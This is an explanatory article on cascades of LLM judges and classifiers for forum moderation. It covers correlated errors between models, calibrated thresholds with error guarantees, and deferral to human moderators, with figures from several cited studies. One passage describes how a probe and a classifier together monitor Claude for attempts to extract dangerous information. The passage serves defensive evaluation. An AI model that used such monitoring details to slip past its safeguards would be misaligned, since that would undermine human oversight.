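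**error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)**

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right or both wrong on 82% of items, so a high overlap alone is weak evidence that they share errors. On the forum's deferred posts, the LLM is right on 66.7% and the classifier on 76.7%, so the expected overlap is 58.9% if their errors are independent. The actual overlap is 70%, with both right on 1,700 posts and both wrong on 400. This gives an error consistency of 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the level expected from independent errors and 1 means identical errors. Because the formula uses overall accuracies, it can't distinguish a shared leaning towards one verdict from shared misreadings of particular posts.

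A test set of 300 deferred posts would contain about 100 LLM errors. If the classifier repeated 40% of those errors, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish 40% from 23% but not from 35%.

### Two decision models and three LLM judges

Rao and Callison-Burch measured repeated errors on 5,003 pairs of an item and a criterion for judging it. The pairs came from seven public benchmarks with human labels, which they divided into nine panels. Two panels had yes-or-no criteria, for chemistry answers and for a chatbot's replies about health. The other seven mostly used scales of three to five levels and covered learners' essays, dialogues, assistants' replies and answers to everyday questions.

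They tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight decision model with 27 billion parameters. They compared each with three LLM judges from their makers' faster, lower-priced "flash" tier: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every judge received the same criterion texts, without examples.

The decision models cost far less than the LLMs. Jev judged all nine panels for $0.063, while Luna cost 29 times as much, DeepSeek 66 times and Gemini 325 times. The Decider cost $0.058, which the same three LLMs exceeded by factors of 32, 73 and 357. When the LLMs read a whole rubric at once, as the decision models do, the smallest ratio fell to 16. The LLMs also took 5 to 350 times as long, but they were significantly more accurate than any one decision model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

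Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether the LLMs would catch a decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven scaled panels. For each model, the three LLMs gave 252 verdicts on 84 errors. They repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 verdicts (96.0%), against 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. They repeated the Decider's in 218 (86.5%), against 47.9% expected. The expected rates are this high partly because the judges tend to err in the same direction. On six of the seven panels, Jev and all three LLMs placed items lower on average than the human raters did.

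Neither more reasoning nor more expensive LLMs changed the result much. The table gives the share of LLM verdicts that repeated the decision model's confident errors, with the expected share in brackets:

| LLM judges | Jev's errors | The Decider's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flash tier, one criterion at a time | 96.0% (50.3%) | 86.5% (47.9%) |
| Flash tier, whole rubric at once | 96.8% (50.7%) | 88.1% (48.9%) |
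| Flash tier, high reasoning effort | 97.2% (51.2%) | 86.9% (47.3%) |
| Each maker's higher tier | 94.8% (52.0%) | 79.8% (47.8%) |

When there are more than two labels, a judge can avoid repeating an error and still be wrong. On the essays, the flash-tier LLMs repeated the Decider's wrong answer in 16 of 36 verdicts, slightly fewer than expected, but the other 20 were even further below the human label. An operator should therefore count verdicts that are wrong in a different way as a separate category.

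The 96.0% also covers only Jev's most confident errors. The LLMs repeated 58% to 68% of all Jev's errors, depending on the panel, compared with an expected 27% to 54%. When Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the errors by Jev's confidence, the share repeated rose from 29.2% in the lowest quarter of the confidence scale to 84.5% in the highest. The expected share also rose on several panels, but on all seven the gap between the actual and expected shares was largest in the highest quarter. The LLMs were thus much less likely to share the errors that Jev would have deferred than those it would have kept.

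### Why the cascades gained so little

Both decision models' confidence predicted their errors to some extent. On six of the seven scaled panels, the AUROC of Jev's confidence was between 0.57 and 0.70, and the Decider's was between 0.60 and 0.78. On the essays, both were close to chance, at 0.49 and 0.52. Rao and Callison-Burch also measured calibration on the two yes-or-no panels, where Jev's ECE was 0.056 and 0.096, and the Decider's was 0.084 and 0.148.

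They then used the recorded verdicts to simulate cascades in which a decision model judged every pair and an LLM took over the uncertain ones. With flash-tier LLMs, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 points with Jev first and 1.7 points with the Decider first. They chose each threshold on the same pairs they used to measure the gain, so these figures are optimistic. When they chose the thresholds on half of the items and tested them on the other half, cascades that started with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels. With more expensive LLMs as the second stage, no cascade beat the best judge of either price tier by more than 1.7 points.

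When a cascade from Jev to an LLM was tuned to match the best LLM judge's accuracy, it cost less than half as much as that judge on seven of the nine panels, though it was often slightly less accurate on new items.

An identity explains why the gain in accuracy was small. On deferred items, a cascade returns the second model's own verdicts, so it can differ from the second model only on the items it keeps:

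**cascade's accuracy − second model's accuracy = share kept × (first model's accuracy on kept items − second model's accuracy on kept items)**

On the assistants' replies, one cascade kept 301 of Jev's verdicts and sent 51 pairs to Gemini. Among those 51, only Gemini was right on 16 and only Jev was right on one, so deferral raised accuracy from Jev's 48.6% to 52.8%. But Gemini would also have been right on five more of the kept pairs than Jev was, so using Gemini for every pair would have raised accuracy to 54.3%.

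Cascades that started with the Decider had a different problem. On six panels, they had to be more accurate than their own first stage, because the Decider was already the most accurate single judge in one of its question formats.

The forum's cascade likewise has to make fewer errors than the classifier alone, as well as fewer than the LLM alone. The cascade makes 1,200 errors, 500 on kept posts and 700 on deferred ones. If the classifier would make 300 errors on the kept posts, its total would be 1,000, and the operator should use it alone. If it would make 800, its total would be 1,500, the same as the LLM's, and the cascade would be better than either. The operator therefore has to test the classifier on some kept posts too.

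### What changes when the LLM goes first

The safeguard runs the LLM first and the classifier second, the opposite of the order that Rao and Callison-Burch tested. Switching the order changes the repeat share, because the same number of shared errors is divided by a different model's total. On the forum, the 400 shared errors are 40% of the LLM's 1,000 errors but 57% of the classifier's 700. Similarly, LLMs repeated 96.0% of Jev's confident errors, but Jev might repeat a quite different share of theirs.

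Rao and Callison-Burch also report how many pairs only one of two models got right. From those counts, it is possible to work out what would happen if a decision model replaced all of Gemini's verdicts:

| Panel | Gemini's errors that Jev corrects | Right verdicts that Jev overturns | Gemini's errors that the Decider corrects | Right verdicts that the Decider overturns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 88 of 196 | 55 of 623 | 74 of 196 | 39 of 623 |
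| Health replies | 33 of 83 | 42 of 323 | 33 of 83 | 50 of 323 |
| Assistants' replies | 28 of 161 | 48 of 191 | 56 of 157 | 28 of 193 |
| Learners' essays | 30 of 1,086 | 284 of 462 | 344 of 1,086 | 77 of 462 |

The first two panels are most like the forum, because their verdicts have two possible values. Jev is right on 80% of all the chemistry pairs, so if its errors were independent of Gemini's, it would correct about 157 of Gemini's 196 errors. It corrects only 88, but it overturns just 55 right verdicts, so it still helps. On the health replies, it does slightly more harm than good.

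These counts include verdicts that Gemini may have given with high confidence. The safeguard would send the classifier only the uncertain ones. An LLM is usually wrong more often on those, and a classifier might share fewer of its errors. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't collect the LLMs' confidence, so nobody can simulate the safeguard from their data.

A larger difference is that Jev and the Decider are general-purpose models, not classifiers trained for a single task. On most panels they probably relied on little more than the written criteria, though the Decider had trained on human labels from the collection that supplied the assistants' replies. The forum's classifier learns from the moderators' decisions, so it could correct errors that Jev would repeat. The study is a good reason to check for shared errors in either order, but the operator has to measure the gain on the forum's own posts.

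### Why such different models make the same mistakes

One possible cause is that human raters follow conventions that the written criteria leave out. On one panel, raters judged whether a reply in a conversation made good use of a supplied fact. Some conversations had the placeholder "_nofact" instead of a fact, and the raters still counted the replies as meeting the criterion. Jev got 16 of 18 such pairs wrong and each flash-tier LLM got 12 or 13 wrong, apparently because they took the criterion literally.

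The essay labels may reflect a subtler convention, since the grammar scale distinguishes "many errors" from "some errors" without defining either by number. The trained raters were scoring English learners in grades 8 to 12 and probably knew what to expect from them. Their labels put 36.3% of the pairs in the top two levels, while neither Jev nor any of the LLMs put more than 4.2% there.

This explanation would be the most hopeful one for the forum. Suppose the moderators always allow jokes about one cheat program, though the rule doesn't mention jokes. Any model that has only the rule may flag those posts, but a classifier trained on the moderators' labels can learn the exception. The operator could also add the exception to the LLM's prompt and see whether the shared errors disappear. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't run such an experiment, so their account of the conventions remains a conjecture.

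A less hopeful explanation is that the labels are disputed, and no classifier can settle those disputes. On the panels with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on pairs the raters had disagreed about. Some of these "errors" may match the minority opinion.

But disagreement among human labelers can't explain all the shared errors. On the health replies, the physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors that Rao and Callison-Burch examined. The LLMs still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, whereas independent errors would have matched it in 10. On the essays, 99.5% of Jev's wrong scores were below the human label, whereas random noise in the labels would have put errors on both sides. An operator can check how much disagreement matters by having two moderators label the posts that both models got wrong.

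The models may also have learned the same mistakes in training. The Decider's published training code uses an OpenAI model closely related to Luna to label synthetic examples, though its developers don't say how many. The Decider could have learned that model's mistakes from these labels, which training on gold labels would prevent. The makers of Jev and the LLM judges don't disclose their training data. Even a classifier trained only on gold labels usually starts from a pretrained encoder, which may have learned from much of the same web text as the LLM.

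Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that they can't separate these causes with their data. An operator may be able to by reading the forum's shared errors. Each cause calls for a different remedy: labels that reflect the moderators' conventions, a clearer rule, or training data that no LLM has labelled.

### Correlated errors among LLMs

Replacing the classifier with another LLM is unlikely to solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of hundreds of LLMs to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they measured how often the models chose the same wrong option:

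| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they had the same maker (by about 7 points) or the same basic architecture (by about 8). More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. Their measure wouldn't work with the forum's two labels, because two wrong verdicts would always match, so the operator has to count how often the models are wrong on the same posts.

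Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. They compared only models from different developers and adjusted for the overlap that high accuracy produces by itself. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture might not be enough to make errors more diverse. Newer LLMs have since replaced those used in both studies, and neither study tested a small classifier trained for one task.

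Shared errors also reduce the value of a vote among several LLMs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) is aptly titled, estimates how many independent judges a panel of *k* judges is worth:

**effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation of their errors)**

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an effective number of 3.51 for ten open-weight judges, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. In the decision-model study, the middle verdict of the three flash-tier LLMs matched Jev's wrong answer on 82 of the 84 confident errors.

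Shared errors are also a reason to keep human labels in the test set. Kim and colleagues found that an LLM judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### What makes errors differ

The strongest evidence that two models can complement each other comes from the Decider's results on two panels. On the panel of assistants' replies, the Decider was right on 63.1% of the pairs, while Gemini, the best of the flash-tier LLMs, was right on 54.6%. The Decider had trained on human labels for all four qualities that this panel measured, so it is the closest thing in the study to a classifier trained on a task's own gold labels.

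The Decider's advantage may have come largely from learning the raters' habits. Always choosing the most common level for each quality would have been right on 60.0% of the pairs, more than any of the LLMs achieved, and the Decider's lead over that method was not significant. However, the Decider agreed with the human labels more than the LLMs did on whether a reply was factually correct. It scored 0.49 and the LLMs scored between 0.18 and 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is also unclear whether the Decider was trained on some of the test items.

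On the essays, the Decider scored 47.1% and Gemini 29.8%. With a different question format, the Decider reached 51.0%, almost the same as the 51.4% agreement between one human rater and another. The Decider's developers don't name these essays among its training sources, and Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for the result. A classifier can therefore avoid errors that all the LLMs make, but the operator can't always predict where it will do so.

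Training on other models' labels can also be more useful when the models differ. In experiments with 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues trained a larger model on labels from a smaller one that had already learned the task. The larger model improved most on tasks where the two initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. Gold labels are still safer for the forum, but this result suggests that knowledge the LLM lacks matters more than the classifier's overall score.

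Other inputs can also give the classifier such knowledge. One panel in the decision-model study contained answers to everyday questions, some by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A rule based only on which of the two had written an answer was right on 68.1% of the pairs. The judges, which read the answers, were right on 65% to 72%, and none differed significantly from the rule, though they did better on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The forum's classifier could receive the destination of a link, the age of the account or the number of complaints from other members. If the LLM has no information that a link leads to a site selling cheats, a classifier with that information can correct the verdict. The operator would have to check that the classifier doesn't flag harmless posts merely because their authors are new.

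A model can also use a different signal from the same text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic detects harmful exchanges with its Claude models by combining a probe, which reads Claude's internal activations while it writes, with a separate classifier, which reads the exchange as text. The paper compares the scores that the probe and two separate classifiers, one about a third the size of the other, gave to attempts to obtain dangerous information. The probe's ranking of the exchanges correlated less with the larger classifier's ranking than the smaller classifier's did, although all three were trained on the same kind of data.

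That difference made an efficient cascade possible. The probe checks every exchange, and when its score is high enough, the separate classifier also judges it and the system combines both scores. In the test, such a cascade used about a hundredth of the computing power that running the separate classifier on every exchange would take. On real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system used about a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier design with a single classifier.

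A lower correlation between scores doesn't necessarily mean a lower share of repeated errors, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report that share. Their probe also monitors the model that writes the text, while a probe for the forum would read the activations of the LLM judging a post, so it might pick up the LLM's misreading. An operator with an open-weight LLM could train such a probe on the forum's gold labels and test it on the same deferred posts as the text classifier. If the classifier corrects 600 errors and overturns 300 correct verdicts, while the probe corrects 550 and overturns 150, the probe is the better second stage because it gets 100 more posts right overall, even though it repeats more of the LLM's errors.

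## Setting the threshold with an error guarantee

Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 ensures that 90% of them are correct only if the LLM's confidence is calibrated, and LLM judges tend to be overconfident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this kind of threshold with GPT-4-turbo, which had to pick the summary or chatbot answer that people preferred. On summaries, with a threshold of 0.9, the kept verdicts reached the target of 90% agreement with the human choice in only 42% of 1,000 runs, each on a random split of the data. On chatbot answers, with a threshold of 0.85, they reached the target of 85% agreement in 0.1% of runs.

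A calibration set lets the operator measure the error rate instead of relying on the assumption. The operator labels some posts, runs the LLM on them and counts how often the kept verdicts are wrong at each threshold. If the operator then picks the lowest threshold at which the observed error is below the target, the true error rate will still exceed the target about half the time, because that threshold leaves no margin for chance variation in the calibration set. When Jung and colleagues chose thresholds this way with GPT-4-turbo, they met the target in 47.5% of runs on the summaries and 54.4% on the chatbot answers.

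### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

The method in *Trust or Escalate* adds that margin. On the forum, it would work like this:

1. The operator chooses a target, such as at most 5% wrong among kept verdicts, and an acceptable chance of missing it, also 5% here. The operator also lists the thresholds to test, from strictest to loosest.
2. The LLM judges every post in the calibration set and gives each verdict a confidence score.
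3. At the strictest threshold, the operator counts the kept verdicts and the wrong ones among them, and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is within the target, the operator tests the next threshold. At the first failure, the operator stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

The upper bound is the highest error rate that could still plausibly have produced so few errors. For *w* errors among *n* kept verdicts and an acceptable failure chance δ, it is:

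**upper bound = the largest R for which P(at most w errors in n verdicts, given error rate R) ≥ δ**

Suppose the forum's calibration set has 1,000 posts:

| Threshold | Kept verdicts | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.97 | 350 | 8 | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| 0.95 | 450 | 13 | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.93 | 520 | 20 | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.90 | 600 | 29 | 4.8% | 6.5% |
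| 0.80 | 700 | 50 | 7.1% | 9.0% |

The test fails at 0.93, so the operator uses 0.95. Going by observed error alone, the operator would have chosen 0.90.

The fixed order matters because an operator who tested many thresholds and picked the best result would have many chances to accept a bad one by luck, meaning one whose true error rate is above the target. With a fixed order, the operator can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

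At 0.95, the LLM keeps about 4,500 of the forum's 10,000 posts instead of 7,000, and the confident errors fall from 500 to about 130. The classifier receives about 2,500 more posts, of which the LLM had misjudged about 370. If the classifier makes more mistakes than that on them, the cascade makes more errors in total, even though the kept verdicts meet their target.

### How many labelled posts the test needs

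If the LLM makes no errors on *n* kept posts, the operator can claim an error rate of at most α once (1 − α)ⁿ is no greater than δ. For a claim of at most 5% error at 95% confidence, that takes 59 kept posts, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. For at most 1%, it takes 299. Any errors raise the number:

| Errors found among kept posts | Kept posts needed for at most 10% error | At most 5% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
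| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

These numbers include only the posts the LLM keeps, so the operator has to label more. At a threshold of 0.95 the LLM keeps 45% of posts, so the operator has to label about 131 to get 59 kept ones. A threshold that keeps fewer than 59 calibration posts cannot pass a 5% test, so the list of thresholds should begin with one that keeps at least 59.

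Using the smallest sample is also a poor plan, because if the true error rate is 2.9%, the chance of finding no errors in 59 posts is only 18%. An operator who finds one can't keep labeling posts until the test passes, because repeated testing again raises the chance of passing by luck. Fixing a larger sample size in advance is safer. No sample, however large, will support a claim that the error rate is at most 1% when the true rate is 2.9%.

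### Simulated annotators

The test works with any confidence score, but a score that separates right from wrong verdicts poorly will leave few verdicts above the threshold. Jung and colleagues therefore designed a score they call simulated annotators. They showed the LLM five choices made by one human annotator and asked it to predict that person's choice on a new pair. They repeated this with examples from four other annotators and averaged the five sets of probabilities. The option with the highest average became the verdict and its average became the confidence, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

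For GPT-4-turbo on a set of chatbot answers, the AUROC rose from 0.642 with ordinary token probabilities to 0.723, and the ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.095. Much of this improvement came from varying the prompt. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the AUROC was still 0.705 and the ECE was 0.113. On the summaries, random labels also produced most of the improvement in ECE, but almost none of the improvement in AUROC.

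They then built a cascade of three LLMs, from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4-turbo, in which each model passed on the items it was unsure of and the last could decline to answer. They calibrated it on 500 items and accepted a 10% chance of missing the target. On the summaries, the cascade met the 90% target in 90.8% of runs and gave a verdict on 55.7% of items. On the chatbot answers, it met the 85% target in 91.0% of runs and gave a verdict on 63.2% of items, with GPT-4-turbo supplying only 17.5% of the verdicts. When GPT-4-turbo judged every item on its own, it never met either target.

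Using five simulated annotators instead of one takes five times as many LLM calls and adds little coverage. On the chatbot answers, coverage rose from 60.9% with one annotator to 63.2% with five, while the cost rose from 0.66 to 2.85 times that of asking GPT-4-turbo about every item once. The forum's operator could start with one annotator.

### Learning a better ranking

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that simulated annotators don't always rank verdicts well. In some of their tests, agreement with people fell as confidence rose. They replaced the average with a small neural network that combines the LLM's probabilities under many selections of example choices into one score. They trained it on pairs of one right and one wrong verdict, and counted a pair as a mistake unless the right verdict scored higher by a set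 margin. A wide margin separates right verdicts from wrong ones more clearly but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the training procedure adjusts it.

The table shows how often each approach met a target of 85% agreement with people, using 500 calibration items and an allowed failure chance of 10%. The last two rows use a cascade of three open-weight LLMs, the largest with 120 billion parameters.

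| Approach | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.85, assuming perfect calibration | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.1% | 31.8% |
| Fixed-order test with simulated annotators | 90.8% | 46.9% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| Fixed-order test with learned ranking | 94.8% | 51.6% | 92.7% | 79.2% |

On two of the four datasets, assuming perfect calibration failed in every run. The learned ranking did best throughout and kept 2 to 6 points more items than simulated annotators, but it needed about 3,000 training examples per dataset. With five examples from each of five annotators, the method as described also requires 155 prompts for every item it scores, which is expensive for a forum that chose a cheap LLM to save money.

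The 51.6% success rate on HH-RLHF, a set of choices between more and less helpful or harmless replies, is far below the roughly 90% that the fixed-order test should achieve in theory, apart from some noise in the test sets. Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to poor ranking, but stopping at the first failed threshold should protect the target even when ranking is poor, though it would keep fewer verdicts. Something else may therefore have gone wrong. An operator should repeat the procedure on many random splits of the forum's own labelled posts and count how often it meets the target.

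### A looser guarantee that keeps more verdicts

Jung and colleagues' guarantee holds for nearly every calibration set an operator might draw. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, aim only to keep the error rate within the target on average over many calibration sets. Their rule amounts to using the lowest threshold for which:

**(wrong kept verdicts + 1) / kept verdicts ≤ target**

On the forum, a threshold of 0.90 just passes, because (29 + 1) / 600 is exactly 5%. The LLM would keep 6,000 of every 10,000 posts instead of 4,500.

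SCOPE was designed for judges that compare two responses. These judges often favour whichever response comes first, so SCOPE runs the judge on each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities. If a judge gives a response a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, so the confidence is low. For Qwen2.5-14B on one dataset, this raised the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.777, but for Llama-3.1-70B it made almost no difference.

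With a 10% target, the error averaged between 9.7% and 9.9% over 1,000 splits for all four judges on all three main datasets. Individual splits varied more. When Badshah and colleagues applied SCOPE to a specialised judge, the error on one dataset averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

The theorem behind SCOPE is also too strong. Suppose a judge decides by tossing a coin, the target error is 40%, and there are three calibration posts. The rule can pass only if all three verdicts are right, which has a one-in-eight chance. It then keeps every future verdict, and half of them are wrong. Otherwise it keeps nothing. The average error of kept verdicts is therefore 50%, above the 40% target. The proof wrongly treats the calibration posts as interchangeable with a new post, although only the calibration posts affect the choice of threshold.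 The problem was evidently small in the experiments, where the scores were informative and each calibration set had 1,000 items, but the fixed-order test has the sounder guarantee.

Badshah and colleagues report that SCOPE kept 1.1 to 3.2 times as many verdicts as *Trust or Escalate* on one dataset. The comparison is unfair to the older method, which has to satisfy a stricter guarantee. Badshah and colleagues also gave it a score with only three values, whereas Jung and colleagues average probabilities.

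### Two thresholds at once

A cascade in which the second stage can also decline to give a verdict needs two thresholds. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets both together for LLMs that judge whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The LLM first judges without outside information. If its confidence is too low, it receives three web search results and judges again. If its confidence is still too low, it gives no verdict and marks the item for human review.

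With a 20% error target, Qwen3-8B could give verdicts on only 5% of the answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The second attempt, which used a different prompt containing search results, raised this to 74%. The same prompt without the search results raised it to 57%, so most of the gain came from the change of prompt. Asking the judge to check its own verdict without new evidence raised it only to 7%. With a 5% error target, the judge kept 12% of its verdicts on the easiest dataset and almost none on the other three.

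The method tries every pair of thresholds and uses the one that keeps the most verdicts, which again makes it more likely that the chosen pair looks good by chance. The average error stayed within the target in the experiments, but the formal guarantee requires a correction for the search. With that correction, coverage at the 20% error target fell from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on another dataset.

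Jung and colleagues avoid this by calibrating the stages one after the other. They set the first model's threshold, remove the items it keeps, and use the rest to set the second model's threshold. With two models, each test gets half of the acceptable chance of failure. If the total is 5%, each test gets 2.5%, and an error-free sample has to contain 72 kept posts instead of 59 to support a claim that the error rate is at most 5%.

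Verdicts with many possible labels need a different approach. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had LLMs choose the best of 5, 10 or 20 responses, and found that confidence became a worse guide to correctness as the number grew. Their method first uses the calibration set to find how long a shortlist must be to contain the right answer with, say, 95% probability. The LLM then picks from the shortlist if its top choice leads by a wide enough margin, and otherwise abstains. If at most 5% of those picks are wrong when the right answer is on the list, the final accuracy is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, provided that a wider lead doesn't make the shortlist less reliable. A forum might need this method if it sorts posts into 20 kinds of offence, but not if it uses only two labels.

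### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits the average error of all kept verdicts, so one group can still have a much higher error rate. At the forum's original threshold of 0.80, 7.1% of the 7,000 kept verdicts were wrong, but the error rate was 30% for the 1,000 "violates" verdicts and 3.3% for the dismissals. An operator who wants a limit on the error rate for flags, or for posts in a particular language or about a particular game, has to test that group separately. Only one post in ten produces a kept flag at that threshold, so getting 59 of them takes about 590 randomly chosen posts.

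Correctness here means agreement with the labels in the calibration set. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, another LLM wrote the main labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer. With those labels and a 15% error target, the judge could keep 56% of its verdicts for Qwen3-14B on one dataset. It could keep none when answers counted as correct only if they matched the reference word for word.

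Random mistakes in the labels make the test too strict. If 5% of the LLM's verdicts are wrong and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, about 14% of the verdicts will seem wrong. *SCOPE* reports that flipping 10% of the calibration labels reduced the share of Qwen2.5-14B's verdicts that were kept on one dataset from 89% to 20%.

Labels that repeat the LLM's mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose the forum's labellers see the LLM's verdicts and accept half of its errors. At the 0.80 threshold, they would find 25 errors instead of 50, and the upper bound would be just under 5%. The test would pass, although the true error rate is 7.1%.

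The calibration posts must resemble the ones the LLM will judge. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated Qwen2.5-32B on an easy dataset and tested it on a harder one, its error rate was 20.3% instead of the intended 10%. Some differences do less harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, they still met their targets in over 90% of runs.

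The classifier's verdicts on deferred posts need a separate test against gold labels, because a test of the LLM's kept verdicts does not cover them.

### Sending posts to a person

If the classifier must also reach a minimum confidence, some posts will meet neither model's threshold. The cascade can send these posts to a moderator.

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes such a system with a small LLM, a large LLM and a human expert, and tests it on general and medical questions. Each LLM answer gets a probability of being right, based on P(True). A statistical model fitted to 100 labelled examples corrects this probability and estimates how uncertain it is. If the small LLM's probability is too low, the large LLM answers instead. If the uncertainty is too high at either stage, the question goes to the expert.

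They choose the thresholds by minimizing a single sum:

**risk = P(wrong answer, not referred) + λ_c × average computing cost + λ_a × P(referred)**

The weight λ_a sets how many errors one referral counts as. If it is 0.3, ten referrals count as much as three errors, so a referral is worthwhile when the automatic answer has more than a 30% chance of being wrong. This sum balances errors against costs but doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. The forum's operator could use it to decide how many posts moderators should see, and then test the verdicts that remain automatic.

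Suppose the LLM's threshold is 0.95 and the classifier would make 900 errors on the 5,500 deferred posts. The operator sends the 1,000 posts on which the classifier is least confident to moderators:

| Final decision by | Posts | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | 4,500 | 130 |
| Classifier | 4,500 | 500 |
| Moderators | 1,000 | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 730 |

Without moderators, the cascade would make 1,030 errors. The 1,000 reviews therefore prevent 300 of them, which is worthwhile if an error does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a review costs.

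Both automatic exits can have an error guarantee. In a calibration set of 1,000 posts, the classifier would decide about 450, with about 50 errors. If each test has a 2.5% chance of failure, the upper bounds on the error rate are 4.9% for the LLM and 14.4% for the classifier. If both thresholds also passed every earlier test in the fixed order, the operator could claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% for the LLM's final verdicts and at most 15% for the classifier's.

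The moderators' errors are easy to overlook. Fanconi and van der Schaar's formula counts no errors on referred questions, and *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) explicitly assumes an expert who answers instantly and perfectly. People also find the referred items harder. When Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each item, on average 90% of them agreed with the majority on items the cascade decided, and 82% on items it declined. So the forum may need two moderators for a disputed post.

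*Fail Fast, or Ask* sets its threshold so that a chosen share of questions goes to the expert, such as the 10% on which the model seems least certain. A forum whose moderators can review only 1,000 posts a day could do the same. This controls the workload but not the error rate, so more mistakes will get through if the posts become harder. If the threshold is tied to an error target instead, harder posts could leave moderators with more than they can review.

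Fanconi and van der Schaar also add each expert answer to their data and adjust the thresholds as answers arrive. This makes good use of labels the forum already pays for, but recalibrating the LLM's threshold still requires random audits of the posts the LLM decided itself. Each new threshold must then pass the test again on posts not used to choose it.

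## Testing the finished cascade and watching it in use

The operator has to test whether the whole cascade makes fewer errors than simpler arrangements before deciding that it is worth running. An error limit on the LLM's kept verdicts isn't enough to show this. The test needs gold-labelled posts that the operator didn't use to train the classifier or set the threshold.

### What the cascade has to beat

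Suppose the forum's classifier, judging all 10,000 posts by itself, would make 1,300 errors. It makes 700 of them on the posts that the LLM defers and 600 on the posts that the LLM keeps. A reviewer should ask for these comparisons:

| What decides the posts | Errors in 10,000 posts |
|---|---|
| The LLM alone | 1,500 |
| The LLM, with 3,000 random posts sent to the classifier | 1,440 |
| The classifier alone | 1,300 |
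| The cascade | 1,200 |
| The cascade with the best threshold for these posts | 1,150 |
| Perfect deferral | 700 |

Comparing the cascade with random deferral shows how much the confidence score contributes. Sending 3,000 random posts to the classifier removes 60 errors, while sending the 3,000 on which the LLM is least confident removes 300. But beating random deferral isn't enough, because its error count falls, on average, between those of the two models. A cascade with 1,350 errors would beat it and still be worse than the classifier alone.

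The last two rows are limits. Perfect deferral would send the classifier exactly the posts that only the classifier gets right, so the remaining 700 errors are posts that both models get wrong. To find the best threshold, the operator tries every threshold on the test posts. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) uses a similar limit for cost. It calculates the largest share of calls to the expensive model that any threshold could save at a given accuracy, then subtracts what the chosen threshold saves. On the forum, a better threshold could remove at most 50 errors, while perfect deferral would remove another 450. The operator would gain more from a better confidence score or deferral rule than from further tuning.

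Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, made all these comparisons on 495 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Their cascade reverses the forum's order. The decision model Jev judges every claim, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then judges the uncertain ones. Balanced accuracy weights supported and unsupported claims equally.

| System | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims approved | Cost per 1,000 claims |
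|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.27% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.83% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
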